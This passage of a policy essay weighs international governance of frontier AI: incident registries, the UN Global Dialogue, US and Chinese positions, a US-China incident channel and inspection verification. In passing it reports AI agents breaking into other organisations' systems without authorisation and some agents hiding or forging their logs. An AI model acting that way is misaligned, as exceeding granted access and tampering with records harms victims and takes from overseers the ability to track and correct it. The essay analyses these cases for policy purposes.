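How an international registry defines an incident matters more than where it is housed. If an international body had copied California's threshold, it would not have recorded the Hugging Face attack. Hoefer describes voluntary guidance, published by American agencies in October, that uses a broader definition. It covers near misses, as well as significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that compromise the limits its operator set, even if no outsider is harmed. Cases where an attacker tricks a model into misbehaving don't count as this kind of incident, but a country whose hospitals had been hacked would want to know about both. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* includes events that could have caused harm, which would catch more warnings but overwhelm the registry with reports unless it sorted them by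 severity.

Honest incident reports put the companies that write them at legal risk. A good report explains what failed and what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this would be as useful to a prosecutor or plaintiff as to a safety engineer. GovAI therefore suggests testing "safe harbours", which give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. In November, the White House task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for developers that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. Such protection gives up some accountability in exchange for information, which is reasonable when a company reports within days. Extending it to companies that wait a month, as OpenAI did, would remove the incentive to report quickly.

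### For and against giving the job to the UN

The best argument for a UN role is that national reporting laws stop at the regulator's borders, but the harm can cross them. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, California may share incident reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies, but the list doesn't include foreign governments. Even if SB 53 had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI could have reported it on time to an office in California without the Australian government learning of it.

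A UN registry would also serve countries that have no institute, regulator or large market to bargain with. They could consult the record of failures before buying a system for their tax office, and would not need a friendly minister in London or Washington to pass on a warning. The British institute's experience suggests that even close allies could use a channel that doesn't depend on goodwill. (The United States would still have to order its companies to use it.)

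Critics can point to how slowly the UN works. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, and it still took almost 36 hours to read one email. A UN office that had to assess each report before passing it on would probably take longer, and an attack can be over in hours. The developer should therefore warn the affected country directly, with the UN keeping the list of contacts and receiving a copy of the warning later. The UN could analyse patterns more slowly, since that is less urgent.

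The risk of leaks is a more serious objection. OpenAI's email described an unpatched hole in a government server. Sending it to 193 governments, some of which employ hackers, would have been reckless. California exempts incident reports from its public records law for similar reasons. An international registry would need to withhold technical details until the victim had fixed the flaw, and perhaps permanently if the same method would work elsewhere. Companies would also want proof that the registry was secure, since it would be an attractive target.

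A UN body could also duplicate existing work. The OECD already works on monitoring and reporting AI incidents, and The Future Society (2026), a non-profit, held international talks on extending that work to serious incidents. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to draw up a single set of global principles for frontier AI. The EU is looking towards a global deal now that the American midterm elections are over, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). A developer that had to file different incident reports with California, New York State, the EU, Australia and the UN would spend time on forms in the days when it should be containing the damage.

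A possible solution is in California's law, which lets the state accept compliance with a federal reporting rule at least as strict as its own, according to the text reproduced by CounselStack. Governments could treat an international form the same way, so that a company filled in one report and sent it to everyone entitled to see it. The OECD could design the form and the UN could extend it to non-member countries, which would be cheaper than building a second system.

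The UN could run a contact list and a registry without investigating companies, which it would be badly placed to do. It has no right of entry and few technical staff, and METR learned what it did because OpenAI gave it access. The two smaller jobs suit an organisation with nearly every state as a member. Their value would depend mostly on the United States, where the developers behind the summer's incidents are based and where the government has not settled whether its own reporting rule is mandatory.

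## Would governments accept international oversight of frontier AI?

The United States and China, whose companies dominate frontier AI, have shown no sign that they would admit international inspectors. Most other governments want the UN involved, but mainly to help them get and use the technology. Almost all of them attended the Dialogue's first meeting, so it is good evidence of what they want.

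### The first Dialogue

The UN General Assembly gave the Dialogue a limited role. Governments and "all relevant stakeholders" meet for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York, to discuss cooperation and share what they have learned. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the UN's development goals and to close digital divides. The seven topics include safe systems, open models, human rights, and the "transparency, accountability and robust human oversight" of AI. Delegates may therefore discuss how to inspect non-military developers, but they cannot require inspections. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards.

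The ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador chaired the first session of the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog EJIL: Talk!, puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 people and 163 national delegations, with over 60 ministers. Even by the lower count, about five in six UN members took part.

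The UN also collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help with skills, data and computing power. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from those who chose to write, so they aren't a representative sample, but the difference makes sense. For a government whose country has no advanced chips, being left behind is a more immediate problem than an AI agent escaping from a foreign laboratory.

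Governments would have to vote for an international AI inspectorate and pay for it. The IAEA administers nuclear safeguards, but it also helps its members with nuclear power and cancer treatment. Most countries would have little reason to fund an AI agency that only policed a few American and Chinese companies.

UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the co-chairs' summary, which lists four areas of "emerging convergence". One is that AI holds great promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, "not access alone". Another is that unequal infrastructure, computing power and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. Hardly any government would object to either statement, and both are the co-chairs' own observations, so no delegation has committed itself to them.

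Human rights were more divisive. CADE lists their protection among the summary's recurring themes, but EJIL: Talk! found no reference to human rights in the statements of Japan, Türkiye or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. The split does not neatly follow wealth or system of government. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the bloc's silence on human rights may only mean that its members could not agree on wording. Leaving a subject out of a short speech is also weaker evidence of opposition than voting against it.

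The same authors found that the statements contained very little about which forum should stop AI from becoming a danger to peace and security. They think universal access to AI is the only recurring theme on which the Dialogue could produce real commitments.

### What the 2027 session could lead to

The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of consulting governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for governing AI. These understandings will feed into the Compact's review later that year and into "further discussions".

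Suppose that Australia, after the Medicare breach, wants governments to warn each other about serious AI incidents. It would have to get the idea through several stages:

1. The co-chairs include it in their consultations, and governments accept it as a common understanding.
2. Governments at the review turn it into a request, for instance for the Secretary-General to draft a reporting form and a list of national contacts.
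3. The Assembly adopts the form by resolution, or states begin to negotiate a treaty.
4. Each government requires its own developers to use the form.

The resolution sets no voting rule for the consultations. If the co-chairs seek consensus, as UN negotiators usually do, one determined government could delay the proposal or remove its substance. Time is also short because the review is due only a few months after the Dialogue. The Assembly may also decide at that review whether to continue the Dialogue.

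Even so, this is the only point in the current timetable when a proposal on frontier AI could move from discussion to an instruction to UN officials. Governments that want this would need to have a text ready before May.

### The American objection

The United States forced a vote on the Panel's members in February 2026. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China.

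Ukraine abstained because it objected to the expert Russia had nominated, a concern unrelated to the American position. Its representative supported the Panel but said the expert helped to manage a large state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest.

The American representative said AI governance "is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate". She called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and invoked national sovereignty. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition in this century.

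The American objection is wrong about the Panel itself, whose forty unpaid scientists summarise research and cannot dictate or regulate anything. It makes more sense as an objection to what the Panel might lead to. The climate panel's reports gave governments a basis for negotiating treaties, so an American official who wants no AI treaty has a reason to oppose the Panel from the start.

The American position has changed before. In March 2024 the United States led the Assembly's first resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which passed without a vote. The Assembly also created the Panel and the Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. But a month later the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected international bodies' attempts to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". In November 2026, President Trump said at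 the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

He made that speech hours before he met Xi Jinping to discuss AI safety. The administration will evidently make agreements on AI with a rival it considers an equal, but it rejects an institution in which 193 states could have a say over American companies.

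### China's support and its limits

China voted for the Panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It has backed a UN role since at least October 2023, when its Global AI Governance Initiative supported discussions on an international institution within the UN framework. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. A body in Shanghai would give China more influence over the agenda than one in Geneva, so the two proposals are less compatible than Chinese officials suggest.

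Xi has said that AI must be "always under human control", and in the summer of 2026 he called for "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems". A government can build all three at home without letting foreigners see the results. The 2023 initiative calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, but it also insists on respect for national sovereignty and does not offer to let foreign inspectors into Chinese laboratories.

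China's past conduct is a little more encouraging than its proposals. It has accepted hundreds of OPCW inspections, including visits to private chemical plants. But those inspectors were looking for weapons that China says it does not have, while AI inspectors would examine an industry it considers vital to its future.

China gives up almost nothing by supporting the two present UN bodies, because neither can demand anything from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Voting for them also earns it goodwill among the developing countries that buy Chinese technology. Its support would be stronger evidence that it accepts oversight if a proposed body had the right to enter AI companies' premises.

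China also has influence on technical standards, where governments face less public attention. In *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that a state-backed Chinese academy leads work on turning an ITU standard for testing general-purpose models into a working test system. Arnaud Taddei of the chip and software company Broadcom, who chairs an ITU study group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it". The people who write the tests help define what counts as a safe model, so an inspectorate might one day enforce standards that American companies had no part in drafting.

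### The EU, the Group of 77 and the middle powers

The EU wants binding rules and has some of its own. When the Assembly voted on the Panel, Cyprus, speaking for the EU and more than a dozen other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, urged the Panel's members to protect their scientific independence. Britain asked the Panel to publish its procedures for writing reports and handling disagreements. Outsiders would need these procedures to judge the Panel's first report, which includes no account of how members settled their differences.

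Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that guarantee developing countries a fair part in governing AI. These countries have the votes to create almost any UN body. They would probably support inspections of the largest developers, which would affect them little, but not if they had to accept restrictions on the open models and imported chips that many of them depend on. Trump added to worries about access in November when he said he would ban American companies from building data centres abroad, although he had not yet discussed the idea with his advisers, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*.

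Some middle powers are more ambitious. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in Shenzhen that the lack of global governance posed an "enormous risk" and that it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Finland and Norway had already asked states to explore an institution that could verify compliance with rules. Spain, which helped to negotiate the Panel's terms and hosted its first in-person meeting, told the Assembly that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable". All these countries could suffer from an accident at a foreign laboratory that they have no say in running. But they have little leverage, because they have few large developers of their own to offer for inspection in return.

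### A commission of leaders and companies

Right after the Dialogue, the ITU launched another body in Geneva, the AI for Good Global Commission, which is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust in it. Its more than 40 members include heads of state, UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese equipment maker ZTE. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, presented the commission with the ITU's head, Doreen Bogdan-Martin.

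Stokel-Walker reports that it has no members from civil society or universities. An open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". Sonia Livingstone, a signatory and child safety expert at the London School of Economics, argues that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear who is being harmed. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now said that participants in the Dialogue had raised the alarm about AI's risks, whereas those at the summit that followed listened to industry explain "what 'good' means".

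Their criticism is fair, though the commission was never meant to supervise anyone. It is modelled on a broadband commission from 2010, which campaigned for internet access and had no power over telecoms companies. An advisory body can reasonably include businesses that build data centres. Their membership becomes a problem if governments treat the commission as the UN's way of holding AI companies to account, because the companies would then belong to the body meant to oversee them. The American and Chinese governments are not members of the commission.

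### The companies before the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they told the Council AI could be a risk to everyone. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke at the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023, but this time the two leading American developers sent their chief executives, after a summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

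The Council has more power than any other UN forum to act on what it is told. It can invite private individuals to give it information but cannot compel them to appear, so Altman had more choice about appearing there than he would before a US congressional committee, which can issue a subpoena. A briefing also creates no obligations, and the United States and China can each veto any action the other members might want to take afterwards.

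The United States argues that the UN should stick to core missions such as peace and security. This argument is weaker against Security Council involvement, because an AI system that can disable hospitals in another country is a matter of peace and security. By this reasoning, Washington should find the Council a more acceptable place to address AI than the General Assembly, especially since it has a veto there.

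### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Two days after the briefing, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, along with a communication channel for incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not explained when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

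In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, two experts differ on which incidents would prompt a warning. The consultant Paul Triolo expects one when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country, which would cover a case like Hugging Face. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, China would probably not have heard about an agent that only copied unpublished health statistics.

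By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying the dialogue had begun. In Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he says he also expects the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would come closer to the testing rule than anything in the Compact, but it would not oblige anyone to test.

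Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This goes further than a November 2024 statement by President Biden and Xi, who agreed only that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

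China's version is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi spoke of jointly preventing security risks and ensuring that AI "remains under human control". The quoted passage does not mention military operations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that both must still decide which operations are "major" and how much human involvement is enough. Without a minimum standard, an officer who approves a list of targets in two seconds could count as human involvement.

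Cooperation has not slowed the competition between the US and China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. By early December the two countries had agreed on a place to talk, a way to send warnings and, according to the US, a promise about military AI, but no way to verify any of it. There is reason for caution, because the first meeting on AI between American and Chinese officials, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not lead to a regular series.

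### When would each power gain from limits?

The two governments gain most from a joint rule when the danger can cross borders and breaking the rule brings little advantage. Proposed rules vary widely in how well they meet these conditions.

| Rule | What both would gain | What a cheat would gain | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn each other of incidents | Less damage, and less risk of mistaking an accident for an attack | It avoids embarrassment | Fairly easy when the victim notices the attack |
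| Test models before release | Fewer dangerous tools for criminals and terrorists | A few weeks' lead | Hard: inspectors need access to the model |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Less risk of accidental war | Faster weapons | Very hard: the evidence is inside secret command systems |
| Cap the size of training runs | More time to make AI safe | Possibly a decisive lead | Hard, though the largest sites are visible |

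The channel Trump and Xi agreed on belongs in the first row. Their understanding on military AI is in the third row, where checking is hardest, so it depends almost entirely on trust.

Governments worry that a rival will be tempted to break international rules on frontier AI. They also worry about what would happen to them if they complied and the rival did not. A government that has no intention of cheating may still refuse to sign because it cannot accept that risk.

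An invented example shows how much verification can help with this. Say that a government values mutual limits at 3 and an open race at 1, while keeping to the limits as its rival secretly pulls ahead would be a disaster worth −10. It thinks its rival will cheat with probability *q*, and inspectors would catch the cheat in time with probability *p*. If they do, both sides go back to racing. The value of signing is then:

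3 × (1 − *q*) + *q* × [1 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*)]

Without inspectors, *p* is 0 and the value is 3 − 13*q*. This is better than an open race only if *q* is below 2/13, so the government will refuse to sign if it thinks its rival is more than about 15 per cent likely to cheat. With inspectors who catch nine cheats in ten, the value is 3 − 3.1*q*, and the government can sign even if it thinks its rival is 64 per cent likely to cheat. Good verification therefore allows an agreement between governments that deeply distrust each other, as Washington and Beijing do.

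To detect a secret training run in time, inspectors would need to notice it within weeks. If they discover it a year after it finished, the honest side has already lost its position, and for this purpose discovering it is no more useful than missing it.

Verification would also put different secrets at risk in China and the United States. To check a cap on training, inspectors would count China's advanced chips. The count would show Washington how well its export controls were working and where smuggled chips had gone, which gives Beijing a good reason to refuse. The United States would have to admit inspectors to data centres that also serve its armed forces, and its companies fear the theft of their model weights. The secure testing machines and privacy-protecting chips now in development would help with the American concerns more than the Chinese one, because for China even a simple chip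 count is sensitive.

The United States and China also have conflicting interests because of their positions in the AI race. VOA reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a Council panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A limit that froze both countries where they are would preserve the American lead, so China would want an exemption or access to chips in return. American officials would see either as helping a rival to catch up. Bessent described the lead of US laboratories as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, and a government that holds this view will be reluctant to trade its lead for inspections.

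### Could a two-power deal come first?

A UN inspectorate that began work without American and Chinese approval would have few frontier developers to inspect. The two governments could more realistically settle the main terms between themselves and then invite others to join, much as Washington and Moscow did with the nuclear treaty. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties negotiated in small groups did better than those negotiated in very large ones, which also supports starting with the two governments.

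The deal could develop from the incident channel. Triolo says each country would first need a domestic system that requires its major AI companies to report serious incidents. China already requires network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, though its rules do not specifically address AI agents. The White House has not settled whether its own reporting rule is mandatory. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold and hire technical staff to run the channel. If the channel worked for a year or two, they could add a common test, for example of dangerous biological knowledge. Each country would test its own models and report the scores.

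A UN body could then be useful to both. They would want the same rule to bind developers in France, South Korea or the Gulf, since otherwise a company could move its training there. Other countries would be more likely to accept it from an institution where they have a vote than from two rivals acting together.

There are serious objections to waiting for this. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most that the relationship can bear. The arrangement also depends heavily on Trump and Xi personally, so it may not outlast them. Trump told Xi that they would "never" have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". And the two powers might write rules that protect their own companies from newcomers and leave out harms that mostly affect others. Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, and would not have learned of it any sooner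 through a private line between Washington and Beijing.

### What could a UN forum do without them?

Many officials in Geneva had already lowered their expectations. Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, said that binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the current political climate. Baerbock admitted that getting 193 states to agree was "almost impossible".

Supporters of the Dialogue still think it is useful. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) describes it as a rare opportunity at a time when other avenues for cooperation are shrinking. At a Global Network Initiative event in Geneva, the moderator argued that norms, standards and meetings can give direction while regulation catches up. Technical standards provide the best evidence for this view. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission, says that following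 an international standard gives a company credibility and "access to markets". A developer may therefore comply with such standards even if its government voted against the forum.

One piece of work that began in Geneva in July could help directly with the problems of that summer. An ITU group, with backing from Huawei, the French defence company Thales and the French and Korean governments, is studying how to verify the identity of AI agents. If agents carried a reliable identifier, a hospital that found one in its network could learn whose it was within minutes. (An agent that had escaped its controls might hide or forge the identifier, as some of OpenAI's agents did with their logs, so the standard would have to make this difficult.)

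Countries can also use a forum to prepare for a change of government. The United States went from leading a UN resolution on AI to voting against the Panel in less than two years, and it could move back as quickly. If it did, governments that had already agreed on definitions and a reporting form could act within months.

Sceptics have strong replies. No standard or discussion would let the UN see a model that a company uses only internally. Constant meetings can also create the impression that someone is in charge, and make it easier for politicians to put off laws that would bind their own companies. At the Geneva summit, Baerbock was asked whether developing countries would get real power over AI's rules or only "a performative seat at the table", and their attendance does not settle this. Going ahead against American wishes is also financially risky, because the United States owes the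 largest share of the UN's regular budget, 22 per cent, and the organisation is already short of cash.

These replies are convincing about inspection, because inspectors could not enter the most important buildings without American consent, even after a vote of 117 to 2. They are much less convincing about spreading warnings, agreeing on a form or helping a small country test a model before its hospitals buy it. A hundred willing governments could do all of that among themselves, using public information and their contracts with developers. For example, they could refuse to buy any AI system whose supplier would not promise to warn them within 72 hours of discovering a breach. A company with customers in all those countries would find it hard to reject that condition.
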